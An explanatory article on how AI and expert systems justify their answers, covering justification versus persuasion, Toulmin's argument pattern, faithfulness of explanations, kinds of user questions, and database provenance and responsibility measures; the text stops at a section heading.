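# How an AI system can justify its answers: what to include and how much to say

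## What a justification is and how it differs from persuasion

A justification is the set of grounds a question-answering system gives for an answer, stated so that the person who asked can accept the answer or question those grounds. Researchers began studying justification in the 1970s, when they built expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's rules to a particular case) and wanted physicians to act on the programs' advice. In the early 1980s, researchers working on databases that people could query in ordinary English took up the subject. Justification now matters in everyday use because language models produce fluent reasons for almost any answer, including a wrong one.

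Suppose an administrator asks a university database "Did John fail physics?" and the system prints "Yes". The administrator may be about to cancel John's place on a later course, and has to decide whether to rely on that answer. The answer doesn't show whether someone mistyped the grade, whether the pass mark changed last year, or whether the program applied the rule for graduate courses to an undergraduate one.

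The question about John comes from *Taking the Initiative in Natural Language Data Base Interactions* (Webber and Joshi, 1982), which sets out the reasoning behind the answer in three lines: anyone who gets below a C fails physics; John got below a C; so John failed physics. The first two lines are premises, the facts or rules that the answer depends on, and the step from them to the third is an inference. A program may also keep a trace, a record of the steps it took, such as which table it opened, which rule it applied, and in what order. A trace becomes a justification only when a person or program selects from it with a reader in mind.

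Webber and Joshi distinguish justification from argument. In their usage, an argument aims to convince the listener, while a justification gives the listener "an informed basis" for accepting the response or for questioning its premises or reasoning. Suppose the system answers an administrator's question about John with "Yes, he got below a C," and the administrator knows that John resat the exam in August. The administrator will reject the answer, so the response fails to convince, but the justification succeeds because it shows which premise to question. Most other writers use "argument" more widely, for any premises offered in support of a conclusion. "Persuasion" is therefore a better name for what Webber and Joshi call argument, an attempt to get the user to accept an answer whether or not the user can judge it.

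Informal logic names several ways to question an answer. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) uses three conditions from the logician Trudy Govier to score how well language models defend their moral verdicts. The premises must be acceptable (reasonable to believe), relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient to support it. The first condition concerns the premises, and the other two concern the inference. Premises can be true and relevant but still insufficient, as John's first grade is if the university counts resits. The models' defences also failed mostly on sufficiency.

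Webber and Joshi divide the work of producing a justification into three questions:

1. What justification does the query call for? This depends mainly on whether the answer fits what the user expected. Somebody who asks whether anyone *still* has unfinished coursework expects that someone does, and a "no" calls for an account of what changed.
2. What justification can the system give? A database that stores only "pass" or "fail" can name the students who failed a course and nothing more. One that stores grades, along with the rule that a C or below fails a graduate course, can report that John got a C and Martha a D, and can add the rule.
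3. What makes a justification clear and understandable? Their answer is to leave out what the reader does not need, and to organise the rest in the way people reason, which may differ from the way the machine searched.

### What a justification can contain

"Premise" and "inference" are coarse labels for deciding what to put on a screen. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a finer set in 1958, and designers of medical software have used it as a template. In *Medical Arguments in an Automated Health Care System*, Shankar, Tu and Musen describe WOZ, an explanation program they built for a system that advises clinicians on high blood pressure. In one example, the system recommends adding a thiazide diuretic, a drug that lowers blood pressure by making the kidneys pass more salt and water. The patient has isolated systolic hypertension, in which only the upper of the two blood-pressure readings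 is high.

| Part | What it is | In the thiazide case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | Add a thiazide diuretic |
| Data | The facts of the case | The patient has isolated systolic hypertension |
| Warrant | The rule that licenses the step from data to claim | This condition is a compelling indication for a thiazide diuretic |
| Backing | Whatever gives the warrant its authority | The national hypertension guideline and the medical literature behind it |
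| Qualifier | How strongly the data support the claim | The strength of the recommendation (the system distinguishes "compelling" from "relative" indications) |
| Rebuttal | Circumstances that would set the warrant aside | The system made an assumption about missing patient data, and the assumption is wrong |

*The Toulmin pattern*, a short reference page from Dstl, Britain's defence research laboratory, shows data, warrant and qualifier together supporting the claim, while backing supports only the warrant. This distinction helps a reader who doubts the claim identify which part they dispute. A clinician who thinks the chart is wrong disputes the data, while one who thinks the guideline is out of date disputes the backing. Backing is close to what builders of expert systems called support knowledge, the facts that explain why a rule holds.

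Designers can use the table as a checklist of what they might include, and they don't need to fill every row for every reader. Before designing WOZ, Shankar and colleagues surveyed 58 primary-care professionals. Most wanted to see at least the rules behind a recommendation, nearly half also wanted the relevant parts of the guideline, and a third wanted references to the medical literature as well.

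The rebuttal row deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a salesman has good reason to fill in the other five rows and leave that one blank. A clinician who learns that the system filled a gap in the chart with an assumption can find the missing value and may then reject the recommendation. But a program can use Toulmin's scheme either to justify or to persuade. Shankar and colleagues hoped to make explanations "more persuasive", and when they showed WOZ to 20 hospital residents and fellows, they asked whether the explanations improved the credibility of the advice. Credibility is useful if the advice is good, but the answers could not show whether the doctors would have caught bad advice.

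### Why designers wanted persuasion too

The mixture of aims goes back to MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program that used if-then rules to advise physicians on treating infections. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by MYCIN's developers, lists five overlapping reasons for wanting an expert system to explain its reasoning: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion.

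Understanding meant that both builders and users could follow the program's knowledge and line of reasoning. Debugging was the earliest use, since the first explanation command simply displayed the current rule to the programmer. Education mattered partly because users who learn something from a system are likely to come back to it. Acceptance meant using a handful of test cases to convince prospective users and managers that the program reached its conclusions in a reasonable way, so that they would trust it on new cases. Persuasion meant convincing a user that a conclusion was correct.

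These purposes differ in how true the account must be. An account that hides a faulty rule is useless for debugging and teaches a student something false, but it may be very effective at winning acceptance.

MYCIN's developers kept persuasion on the list because physicians carry moral and legal responsibility for what they do to patients. Physicians must therefore understand why a recommendation is appropriate, and sometimes they need to be persuaded that it is. Wallis and Shortliffe, in the companion chapter *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, say this typically happens when the user did not expect the advice. If correct advice comes without an explanation, a surprised physician may ignore it, to the patient's detriment.

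But an expert's responsibility for a decision is also a reason to make a system's advice easy to reject. In a 1973 essay that the MYCIN group said greatly influenced them, G. Anthony Gorry asked that a medical program identify the steps and facts it used so that the expert could correct them. American device law is now closer to Gorry's view. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets the criteria under which some decision-support software is not regulated as a medical device. One criterion is that the software must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. This wording, as quoted in the law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), does not require the professional to agree.

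The same account can both inform and persuade when the answer is right and the grounds for it are good. These aims conflict when the answer is wrong or its support is weak, because an informative account should then make the user less willing to accept the answer, while a persuasive one would still encourage acceptance. The harm to avoid is false acceptance, in which the user accepts a wrong answer.

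The conflict is hardest to notice in fields where nobody can quickly check the answer, such as auditing. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, found that explanations made a program's advice more acceptable to 20 practising auditors, but greater acceptance is an improvement only if the advice was sound. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, separates descriptive explanations from persuasive ones and warns that selecting explanations by how people respond to them could perpetuate cognitive biases. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of convincingness for its own sake as an ethical issue, because an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct.

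### Other uses of the word

Some researchers use "justification" differently from Webber and Joshi. In *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, Fennel and Johannes reserve it for a formal proof and use "explanation" for an account of only the part that the user did not understand. They credit this distinction to William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers. By that standard, "Yes, he got below a C" is an explanation, not a justification. In *Argument-based explanation of logic programs*, Bench-Capon, Lowes and McEnery hold that a satisfactory explanation of a logic program has to take the form of an argument rather than a proof, and they adapt Toulmin's scheme to produce one.

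In medical ethics, justification can require more. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) argue in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* that a treatment decision is justifiable to the patient only if it fits the patient's values and the patient can see that it does. Even with every row of the table filled, the thiazide recommendation could fail that test for a patient who would rather live with high blood pressure than with the side effects.

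### Complete, succinct and faithful

Three qualities of a justification are easy to confuse. A justification is complete if it states every premise and inference the answer needs, succinct if it states no more than its reader needs to judge the answer, and faithful if its stated reasons match what produced the answer. It can have any one of these qualities without the other two.

A justification can be complete without being understandable or showing how the answer was found. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day later, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain the language and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct. No human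 could read it all. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the checks establish the result without explaining it, and that Alpöge put the written versions at more than 250,000 pages. The code is also not a faithful account of how Alpöge and Claude found the proof, which took months of repeated, guided attempts, because checking the proof doesn't require that history.

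Shortening the proof to make it readable can remove part of the justification. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working guide in the style of ordinary number theory, but it rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. A later Lean version came down to about 76,000 lines with nothing lost, so some of the original bulk was avoidable, but people still wouldn't read that much code to form a judgement.

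For an administrator who knows the pass mark, "Yes, he got below a C" is succinct but not complete, because it leaves out the rule. Suppose also that the program never consulted the grade. It read a "failed" flag in John's file, and a separate routine fetched the grade afterwards to have something to print. The grade is real and supports the answer, but the program did not use it to reach the answer.

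The same program's log is an example of an explanation that is only faithful. It lists each of several thousand student records the program scanned, then John's, then "rule 14 applied, result: fail". Every line matches what the program did, but the log is far too long and still omits a premise, the content of rule 14.

How much unfaithfulness matters depends on what the user does with the reasons. Webber and Joshi accepted that the justifications a system might give are related to how it arrived at the answer but not equivalent to it. With John's grade that seems right, since the administrator can look the grade up. Unfaithfulness becomes a problem when the user treats the stated reasons as evidence about the system itself. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with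 an account that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They argue that an account that is plausible (their word for convincing) but unfaithful may be the worst case.

An explanation can also help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, but would learn nothing from them about how the system decided. Current research therefore scores these properties separately. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists faithfulness, plausibility and utility (whether the explanation helps users do what they set out to do). Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any readable account of a large model can be perfectly faithful, since it has to simplify,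 and they prefer to ask whether it is faithful enough for its intended use.

The gap between a language model's reasoning and its justification can be measured, at least roughly. Henselmans and colleagues compared the text that models wrote before reaching a verdict on a moral dilemma with the justification they gave afterwards. For every model they could compare, the two used different types of argument on at least 20% of the dilemmas. A user who challenges the stated argument may therefore be challenging one that played no part in the verdict. A mismatch does not prove that the justification was unfaithful, though, because some of the "reasoning" was only a summary supplied by the model's developer, and a decision can have more than one good reason.

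## Finding out what the user wants explained

"Why did John fail physics?" is one question with several possible answers. An administrator may want John's grade. John himself may want to know why he failed when a friend with the same grade passed, and the programmer who maintains the database may want to know which rule the program applied. Premises that satisfy one of them can be useless to the others, even when every premise is true. Before choosing what to show, a designer (or the system, during the conversation) has to narrow the request down:

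1. Identify the type of question. "How did you work that out?", "Why didn't you count the resit?" and "What does 'incomplete' mean?" call for different kinds of information.
2. Work out what the user expected. Someone who expected John to pass needs to see what went wrong, while someone who expected him to fail may need only the grade.
3. Find the contrast the user has in mind. "Why did John fail?" can mean "rather than pass" or "when Anna didn't".
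4. Find out what decision depends on the answer. An administrator about to cancel John's place needs to know whether the grade is final. A tutor planning extra lessons needs to know which topics he got wrong.

### The kinds of question people ask

MYCIN's developers put the type of question first. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, advise designers to choose the types early, because the choice affects how they build everything else. With MYCIN as their worked example, they list nine things that a consultation program should be able to explain:

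- how it made a decision
- how it used a piece of information
- what it decided about some part of the problem
- why it did not use a piece of information
- why it did not reach a certain decision
- why it needed a piece of information
- why it did not need a piece of information
- how it will find something out, while the consultation is still going on
- what it is doing at the moment, again during the consultation

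The entries about what the program did *not* do are the hardest to answer, but they are especially useful for catching mistakes because nothing on the screen draws the user's attention to an omission. *Explanation and dialogue* (Gilbert, 1989) points out that a conclusion usually has one derivation, but there are indefinitely many reasons why some other conclusion didn't follow, and almost all of them would seem irrelevant to the user. MYCIN kept the task manageable by reporting only what had blocked the rules that could have led to the missing decision.

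Scott and colleagues tried to anticipate what users would ask. Swartout instead collected users' actual questions, as he describes in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981). In the spring of 1979, he had medical students and fellows run the Digitalis Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at slightly too high a dose. They asked questions aloud while using the program, and Swartout answered them in person and taped the sessions.

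Some questions were about the program's methods. One user asked how it calculated its "body store goal", its target for the amount of the drug in the patient's body, because the figure was "a little lower than I anticipated". Other questions asked for the reasons behind an action, such as "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" (The patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis.) Others were about what terms meant. When the program asked whether the patient's renal function was stable, a user wondered whether "stable" included kidneys that worked badly but weren't getting worse, which it did.

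The Digitalis Advisor could answer only the questions about methods. A user who typed "why?" when prompted for the serum calcium level learned that the program was checking sensitivity due to calcium, as a step towards beginning therapy. The reply omitted the medical reason, which is that high calcium adds to one of the drug's dangerous effects on the heart. Swartout's next system was designed to give such reasons but did not address confusion over terms, which is also missing from MYCIN's list. This gap matters because a physician who misreads "stable" may type in the wrong answer, and the program will then apply correct reasoning to a false premise.

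Swartout's trials show that these questions come up, but he made no formal analysis and gave no counts, so we can't tell how often. In a survey from about the same time, *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, on a five-point scale scored from -2 to +2. The ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions scored highest, at 1.42, followed by being portable and available at any time, at 1.14. The physicians gave negative scores to the demands that a program never make an error in treatment planning (-0.25) and never make a wrong diagnosis (-0.45).

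The sample leaned towards physicians who were already interested in computing. Eighty-five had registered for a 1980 Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were those who replied out of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated local physicians. Reassuringly, the two groups did not differ noticeably in their demands, but almost everyone had some tie to a single medical school. The survey is good evidence that physicians wanted explanations. Its bigger limitation for a designer is that it doesn't show which explanations they wanted, because the statement about explanation didn't separate methods from reasons or from the meaning of terms.

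Later researchers compiled more complete lists of questions. In 2009, Lim and Dey collected crowd workers' questions about context-aware software, which adapts to a user's situation, and sorted them into types such as "why", "why not", "how" and "what if". *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) adapted those types to machine learning. Unlike MYCIN's list, theirs includes what would have to change for the system to give a different prediction and what could change without altering it. It also covers questions about the training data, output and performance.

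Liao and colleagues then tested the list by interviewing 20 designers and user-experience specialists working on IBM products. Participants reported 170 questions that users ask, and the list covered 124 of them. Nearly half of the other 46 were too specific to one product to generalise, and the researchers used the rest to add five new forms of question. A ready-made list therefore covers most of what users ask, at least as designers remember it. A follow-up paper, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), turns the list into a design method that starts from users' questions and chooses explanation techniques to match.

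### Expectations and decisions

Swartout's user volunteered that the dose target was lower than expected. Most people don't state their expectations outright, but a listener can often infer them from their wording. In Webber and Joshi's example about unfinished coursework, an administrator asks, "Does anyone still have an Incomplete in CSE110?" The word "still" shows that the administrator expects that somebody does.

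If the answer is yes, the system only needs to give a fact that confirms the administrator's expectation, such as that John has one. If the answer is no, the administrator's belief is out of date, and the useful support is the event that changed the situation, such as the last student making up the work on 1 December. Listing a final grade for every student on the course would prove the "no" more fully, but it would be a worse reply.

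Some questions rest on a false assumption. An administrator who asks "Is John taking four courses?" assumes that John is a student. If he is a student and is taking three, the system can say "no" and name the three, so the administrator can check the count. If he isn't a student, a bare "no" is true but leaves the administrator with that false belief. Webber and Joshi would have the system say that John can't take any courses because he isn't a student.

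Gilbert argues that, outside settings such as exams and courtrooms, people want explanations mainly when something defies their expectations. On this account, users of advice programs seldom start with a prediction. They read the advice and ask for an explanation only if they can't make sense of it. That seems right for a layperson asking about welfare benefits, the subject of a system Gilbert helped to build. It fits experts less well, since the user in Swartout's trial evidently had a figure in mind before the program produced one. A novice needs enough explanation to make sense of the advice, while an expert who disagrees with it needs to see where the program's reasoning differs from their own.

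Webber and Joshi wanted the system to build a model of what each user believes, so that it could tell these cases apart. Gilbert was sceptical because a typical session supplied so little evidence that a program could sort users into only a few crude types, such as "naive" and "expert", and because more ambitious models assumed that people have definite plans, which they often don't. A long conversation with a language model supplies more evidence than the sessions Gilbert had in mind, but a new user's first question still supplies little.

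The decision that depends on the answer is often easier to discover, because it is part of the user's job. One designer whom Liao and colleagues interviewed worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. Its users want to know the cause of a predicted delay so they can decide what to do. They can do nothing about a storm, but a phone call may fix a smaller problem. An accurate list of the variables that weighed most in the prediction might still not help them decide whether to call.

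Users need different information for other decisions. Another designer suggested that a user who worries about their own bias may want the evidence on both sides. The same designer, who worked on a clinical decision-support tool, reported that doctors disliked explanations amounting to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it". The doctors already knew how to choose a treatment and wanted help with everything around the choice.

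### Why this rather than that

Even when the type of question and the decision are clear, a "why" question may not specify what the user is comparing the answer with. Rochowiak's *Simple Explanations and Reasoning* uses the example "Why did part-234 fail?" Suppose that part 234 is a pump whose filter a technician forgot to replace, and that part 123 is an identical pump with its filter in place.

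| What the user means | A good answer |
|---|---|
| Why did part 234 fail rather than keep running? | Grit got into the bearing, and the bearing seized. |
| Why did part 234 fail when part 123 didn't? | Part 234 had no filter. |
| Why does the program conclude that part 234 failed? | The pressure reading behind it is zero, and a rule links zero pressure to pump failure. |

All three answers are true, but each is a poor reply to the other two questions. The first traces a chain of events, the second gives a difference between two objects, and the third gives the program's grounds for believing that the failure occurred, which may have nothing to do with its cause. Rochowiak complains that the usual "why" and "how" commands of expert systems give only the third kind of answer, so a mechanic who asks why a part failed learns only the reasons for thinking it did.

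Philosophers call the thing that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. Rochowiak adds the useful test of whether both could have been true. A pump can't fail and keep running, so explaining why it failed also explains why it isn't running. But if the user asks why this pump failed rather than part 123, a full answer has to say something about part 123 as well, because both pumps could have failed.

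In practice, users rarely state the foil. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tried guessing it in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024). Their 628 online participants chose the best exercise for fictional people such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The simulated AI recommended pilates for her. A second model, fitted to the choices of earlier crowd workers, predicted that many people would pick resistance training.

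The program scored both exercises on intensity, goal and preference, subtracted one set of scores from the other, and kept only the points on which they differed. A language model used these differences to explain that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. A comparison group saw an ordinary explanation, which listed everything in favour of pilates and mentioned no alternative.

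Participants did five tasks alone, fourteen with help, and five more alone. On the last five, those who had seen the contrast with the predicted choice got 47% right, against 39% for those who had seen the ordinary explanation and 32% for those who had had no AI. (These figures are adjusted for how well people did at the start.) Those who had seen a contrast with a randomly chosen foil got 41%. This suggests that predicting the foil well helps, although the difference between the predicted and random foils was not statistically significant.

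People learned something from the contrast, but it did not protect them from bad advice. When the AI recommended a poor exercise, participants followed the recommendation 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. This may be partly because the program compared its wrong suggestion with another wrong one on those trials, so the comparison never showed participants the right exercise.

### What to do about an ambiguous "why"

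The command language of early expert systems made the ambiguity worse. When MYCIN asked a question, the user could type WHY to find out why the program needed the information. To find out why it had concluded something, the user had to type HOW. Gilbert thought the wording of a question was such a poor guide to what the user wanted that designers should instead classify the possible answers by the kind of knowledge each draws on. Gilbert's scheme has about twenty types of answer, and MYCIN's WHY and HOW provide only two of them.

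To guard against misreading a question, MYCIN restated it before answering. When the program asked whether an infection was hospital-acquired and the physician typed WHY, it first printed its interpretation, which was that the physician wanted to know why this was important to determine. The restatement takes only one line and lets the user spot a misreading, but it doesn't correct it. A physician who wanted to know why hospital infections tend to involve different bacteria would see that MYCIN had misread the question, and would have to find another way to ask it.

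A system can go further and ask the user what they want explained. In Rochowiak's design, the user refines the bare question into a contrast, the system checks whether the question's assumptions are true, and the user then says whether the question is about the program's reasoning or about the thing in the world. This establishes what the user wants but adds steps every time, including the many times when the system's first guess would have been right. Buçinca and colleagues have some indirect evidence about this burden. In another version of their experiment, participants chose an exercise before seeing any advice, and the program used that choice as the foil instead of predicting one. These participants learned no more than those who saw a predicted foil, and they reported feeling less competent and less free in their choices. Being corrected after committing to an answer may be more annoying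 than being asked "do you mean A or B?", so the result is only a warning that asking could have similar drawbacks.

With a menu of questions, the user doesn't have to compose one. Bader's *Probably Asked Questions* proposes a menu for rooms full of networked devices, where people may not understand what the equipment is doing. The software uses the state of the room and the user's possible intentions to generate a list of likely questions with answers. A menu also shows people what they can ask, but limits them to questions that somebody thought of in advance.

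As an alternative, Gilbert suggests that it is often better for the system and the user to build an explanation together than for the system to hand over a finished one. In conversation, people guess what the listener knows, say something short, and repair it when it fails. Suppose the system tells an administrator that John failed because he got below a C, and leaves out the pass mark because it assumes she knows it. If she knew his grade but not the pass mark, she can say "Oh, so you need a C to pass?" or ask why a D counts as failing. Either reply shows that the system guessed wrong about what she knew, and the first supplies the missing premise without further explanation from the system.

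In a strategy Gilbert calls "maximum presumption", the system assumes that the user knows everything needed and waits for a complaint. This keeps replies short and needs no elaborate model of the user, but it works only if the user notices that something is missing. A user who has accepted a wrong answer won't ask. Gilbert also reports that people rarely ask computers for explanations, although explanations are common in conversations between people. They also rarely asked in experiments where a hidden person played the computer, so poor software can't be the whole reason. People may not ask because they don't expect to get an explanation.

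### Suggesting questions

Language models removed the need for special commands but not this reluctance. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, built a system in which a conventional planning program works out which goals conflict, and language models translate between it and the user. In a pilot study, lay users often struggled to formulate questions. They used the explanations less than the researchers had intended and asked only a narrow range of questions. The researchers therefore added a component that suggests one to three relevant questions as buttons above the text box.

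In this system, the right answer depends on the type of question, even when the underlying facts are the same. Suppose a family can't both cook dinner and get to a sports match. "Why isn't dinner in the plan?" and "Can we fit dinner in?" rely on the same calculation of conflicts, but the answer to the first names the clashing goal, while the answer to the second is simply no. The answer to "How can we find time for dinner?" gives the remedy, which is to cancel the match.

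In the main study, 131 people had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. They chose from 19 goals, each worth points, with 224 conflicts among them. About half picked their questions from a fixed menu and received standard replies. The others could type freely or click a suggested question, and 61.7% of their questions were suggested ones. The researchers checked 100 questions from this group and found that the language model had interpreted 91 correctly. Most of the errors were wrong decisions about where to send the question, including needless requests for clarification, so a system that asks for clarification too readily can annoy users. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, which is small and now old, and current models would probably do better.

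The conversational group found the explanations more helpful, but their plans scored only slightly higher, averaging 20.8 out of 27 against 20.5 for the menu group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Within the conversational group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher. The questions may have helped, or keener participants may have both asked more and planned better. Half of the conversations ended after one question and one reply, so many users either got what they needed at once or didn't pursue the matter further.

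Suggestions also influenced what people asked. The conversational group relied heavily on questions about whether a goal was possible, probably because the system kept suggesting that they ask whether they could add other goals while keeping the current ones. Suggestions could instead include questions that users seldom think of, such as why the system ignored a certain fact. This experiment couldn't test whether that would help people catch a wrong answer, because participants were looking for a better plan and had no faulty answers to detect.

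## Showing the facts an answer rests on

Once a system has worked out what the user wants explained, it can often justify its answer by showing the facts it rests on, such as a grade in a table or a sentence in a document. Facts are the easiest part of a justification to check, because the user can look them up without understanding the program. Choosing which facts to show is harder, because an answer may depend on thousands of records or on the absence of one.

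### Correcting a false belief

Sometimes the most useful fact to show is that the question assumes something false. Kaplan, in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, imagines a user asking a typical 1970s database program which students got an F in the course CIS500 in spring 1977. The program prints "Nil". The user then asks whether anyone failed ("No") and how many people passed ("Zero"). The program reveals that the course didn't run that term only when the user asks whether it did. Every reply was correct, but a user who stopped after the second would have concluded that the whole class had passed.

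Kaplan calls this behaviour "stonewalling" and traces it to what questions take for granted. "What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?" presupposes that John has weekly lessons, since every direct answer implies it. For "Did Sandy pass the prelims?", only "yes" implies that Sandy took the exams, because "no" is also true if Sandy never took them. Kaplan calls something a presumption of a question if all the direct answers imply it, with at most one exception. Anyone who thought Sandy hadn't taken the prelims would already know the answer and have no reason to ask. If Sandy never took them, a bare "no" therefore seems to confirm the user's false belief that Sandy did.

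Kaplan's own program, CO-OP, looked for false presumptions by breaking the question into parts. For "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" it built a graph linking four sets: students, Fs, courses and Linguistics. If the full query returned nothing, CO-OP ran each connected piece of the graph as a smaller query to check whether the database held any students, any Linguistics courses, any students with Fs, and so on. If there were no Linguistics courses, it replied "I don't know of any linguistics courses", which also answers the original question. The method needs no knowledge about universities, so a programmer could move it to another database unchanged.

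CO-OP could detect only the beliefs that a question's wording revealed. *An Overview of Cooperative Answering* (Gaasterland, Godfrey and Minker, 1992) gives an example that it would miss. A user who believes that most associate professors have tenure asks whether Sam is an associate professor. The helpful reply is "Yes, but he doesn't have tenure". The question doesn't mention tenure, so to add that fact, the system needs some idea of what the user will infer from a plain "yes".

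### Which facts support a "yes"

Most questions don't rest on a mistake, and then the system has to find the facts that support its answer. For the graduate course in which John got a C and Martha a D, Webber and Joshi give three possible replies to "Did anyone fail CIS531?", each with more support than the one before:

- Yes, John and Martha.
- Yes, John got a C and Martha a D.
- Yes. A C or below fails a graduate course, and John got a C and Martha a D.

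Each reply gives an administrator something more to question: first the names, then the grades, then the pass mark.

Database theorists later defined exactly what it means for an answer to rest on certain facts. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) gives a definition that goes back to *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Wang-Chiew, 2001). A witness for an answer is a set of stored records that would produce the same answer if the database contained nothing else. A witness is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also a witness.

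To apply this to CIS531, give each record a letter:

- r: a C or below fails CIS531
- j: John got a C
- m: Martha got a D
- a: Anna got an A

(Databases usually keep rules in the query and not among the records. As Bourgaux, Ozaki and Peñaloza (2023), in *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics*, point out, it is easy to get round this by adding one labelled fact for each rule.)

The set {r, j} is a witness for "yes", because the rule and John's grade are enough to show that someone failed. The whole database {r, j, m, a} is also a witness, although Anna's A has nothing to do with the answer. There are six witnesses, but only {r, j} and {r, m} are minimal. The difference grows quickly with the size of the class. If 30 students took the course and only John and Martha failed, there are still only two minimal witnesses but more than 800 million witnesses in total, since any combination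 of the other 28 grades can be added.

A program can find them by carrying the letters through the calculation:

1. It combines the rule with John's grade to conclude that John failed. This step needs both records, so it multiplies their letters: r·j.
2. It combines the rule with Martha's grade in the same way: r·m.
3. It tries the rule on Anna's grade. An A doesn't meet the condition, so this combination counts as zero.
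4. The question asks whether *anyone* failed, so the program drops the names. Two separate derivations now lead to the same "yes". Either would do, so it adds them: r·j + r·m.

This expression is the answer's provenance, a record of which stored data the answer came from. A product means that the answer uses the records together, and a sum that it could use either alternative. Each term here is one of the two minimal witnesses. The expression factorises into r·(j + m), which means "the rule, and either of these grades".

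A reader can learn more by replacing the letters with numbers. If every record's letter is set to 1, the expression equals 2, the number of ways to reach the "yes". If John's grade turns out to be a mistake, j is set to 0, which leaves r·m, so the answer is still "yes". If r is 0, nothing is left, and the "yes" no longer holds.

Bourgaux and colleagues describe other kinds of arithmetic that work on the same expression, including one that computes the security clearance a reader needs. Multiplying takes the stricter of two levels, since the reader must see both records, and adding takes the more lenient, since one derivation is enough. Suppose the rule is public, John's grade is confidential and Martha's is secret. The expression then evaluates to "confidential", so the system can give an administrator with that clearance a full justification that mentions only John.

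The probabilities of the facts behind an answer can't be added. Suppose the rule is certain, John's grade has a 90% chance of being right, and Martha's has an 80% chance. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one grade is right is 98%, whereas addition would give an impossible 170%. Trio, a database system that Cheney and colleagues discuss, calculates its confidence values from provenance in this way.

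Showing users provenance also has drawbacks. Two queries that always return the same answers can have different provenance, because an unnecessary step in a query adds extra letters. If the programmer's query for failing students also looked up some other grade on the same course, {r, j, a} could appear in the record of how the system reached "yes". Cheney and colleagues show that, for a large class of common queries, the minimal witnesses stay the same however the programmer writes the query. Minimal witnesses are therefore better to show users, and the full expression is more useful to whoever maintains the program.

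The scheme fits averages and totals poorly because provenance expressions of this kind don't capture aggregation, as *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) illustrates. An average also depends on every value that went into it, so the average grade in CIS531 has no short witness.

### Which facts to mention first

If an answer has two minimal witnesses, the system can print both. Real answers can depend on far more records, and then it helps to know which ones matter most. *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2010) measures how much each record matters with a number called responsibility.

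A record's responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the size of the smallest set of other records that meets two conditions. Removing the set leaves the answer unchanged, and removing this record as well reverses it. If no such set exists, the record's responsibility is 0.

| Record | What to remove first | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| r (the rule) | Nothing | 1 |
| j (John's C) | m | 1/2 |
| m (Martha's D) | j | 1/2 |
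| a (Anna's A) | Nothing would make it decisive | 0 |

The rule ranks first because the answer would not be "yes" without it. John's and Martha's grades tie because either one would still support the answer if the other were removed. If ten students had failed, the rule would still score 1, but each grade's score would drop to 1/10. A sensible short reply would then give the rule and one or two examples instead of all ten names.

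Meliou and colleagues illustrate the ranking with a query to a film database. A user asks for the genres of films directed by "Burton", meaning Tim Burton. The results include Fantasy and Horror, as expected, but also Music and Musical, which together depend on 137 records. For Musical, four records share the top score of 1/3: the film *Sweeney Todd*, which is Tim Burton's only musical, and the entries for the directors Tim, David and Humphrey Burton. The user can now see that the query matched everyone with that surname, not just Tim Burton. Humphrey Burton's film *Manon Lescaut* scores only 1/5, which seems right because the director's name explains more than any one of his films.

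Responsibility measures how much the answer depends on a record, which may differ from how much the user needs to hear about that record. An administrator who set the pass mark for CIS531 doesn't need to be told the rule, even though it has the highest responsibility. Meliou and colleagues partly deal with this by letting the designer or the user choose which records to treat as possible causes. Treating the rule as background leaves only the grades to rank. A program can quickly find all the causes for ordinary queries that combine tables, but calculating the exact responsibilities is NP-hard for some of these queries, so no known method is fast on every large database.

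### Why a "no" needs more support

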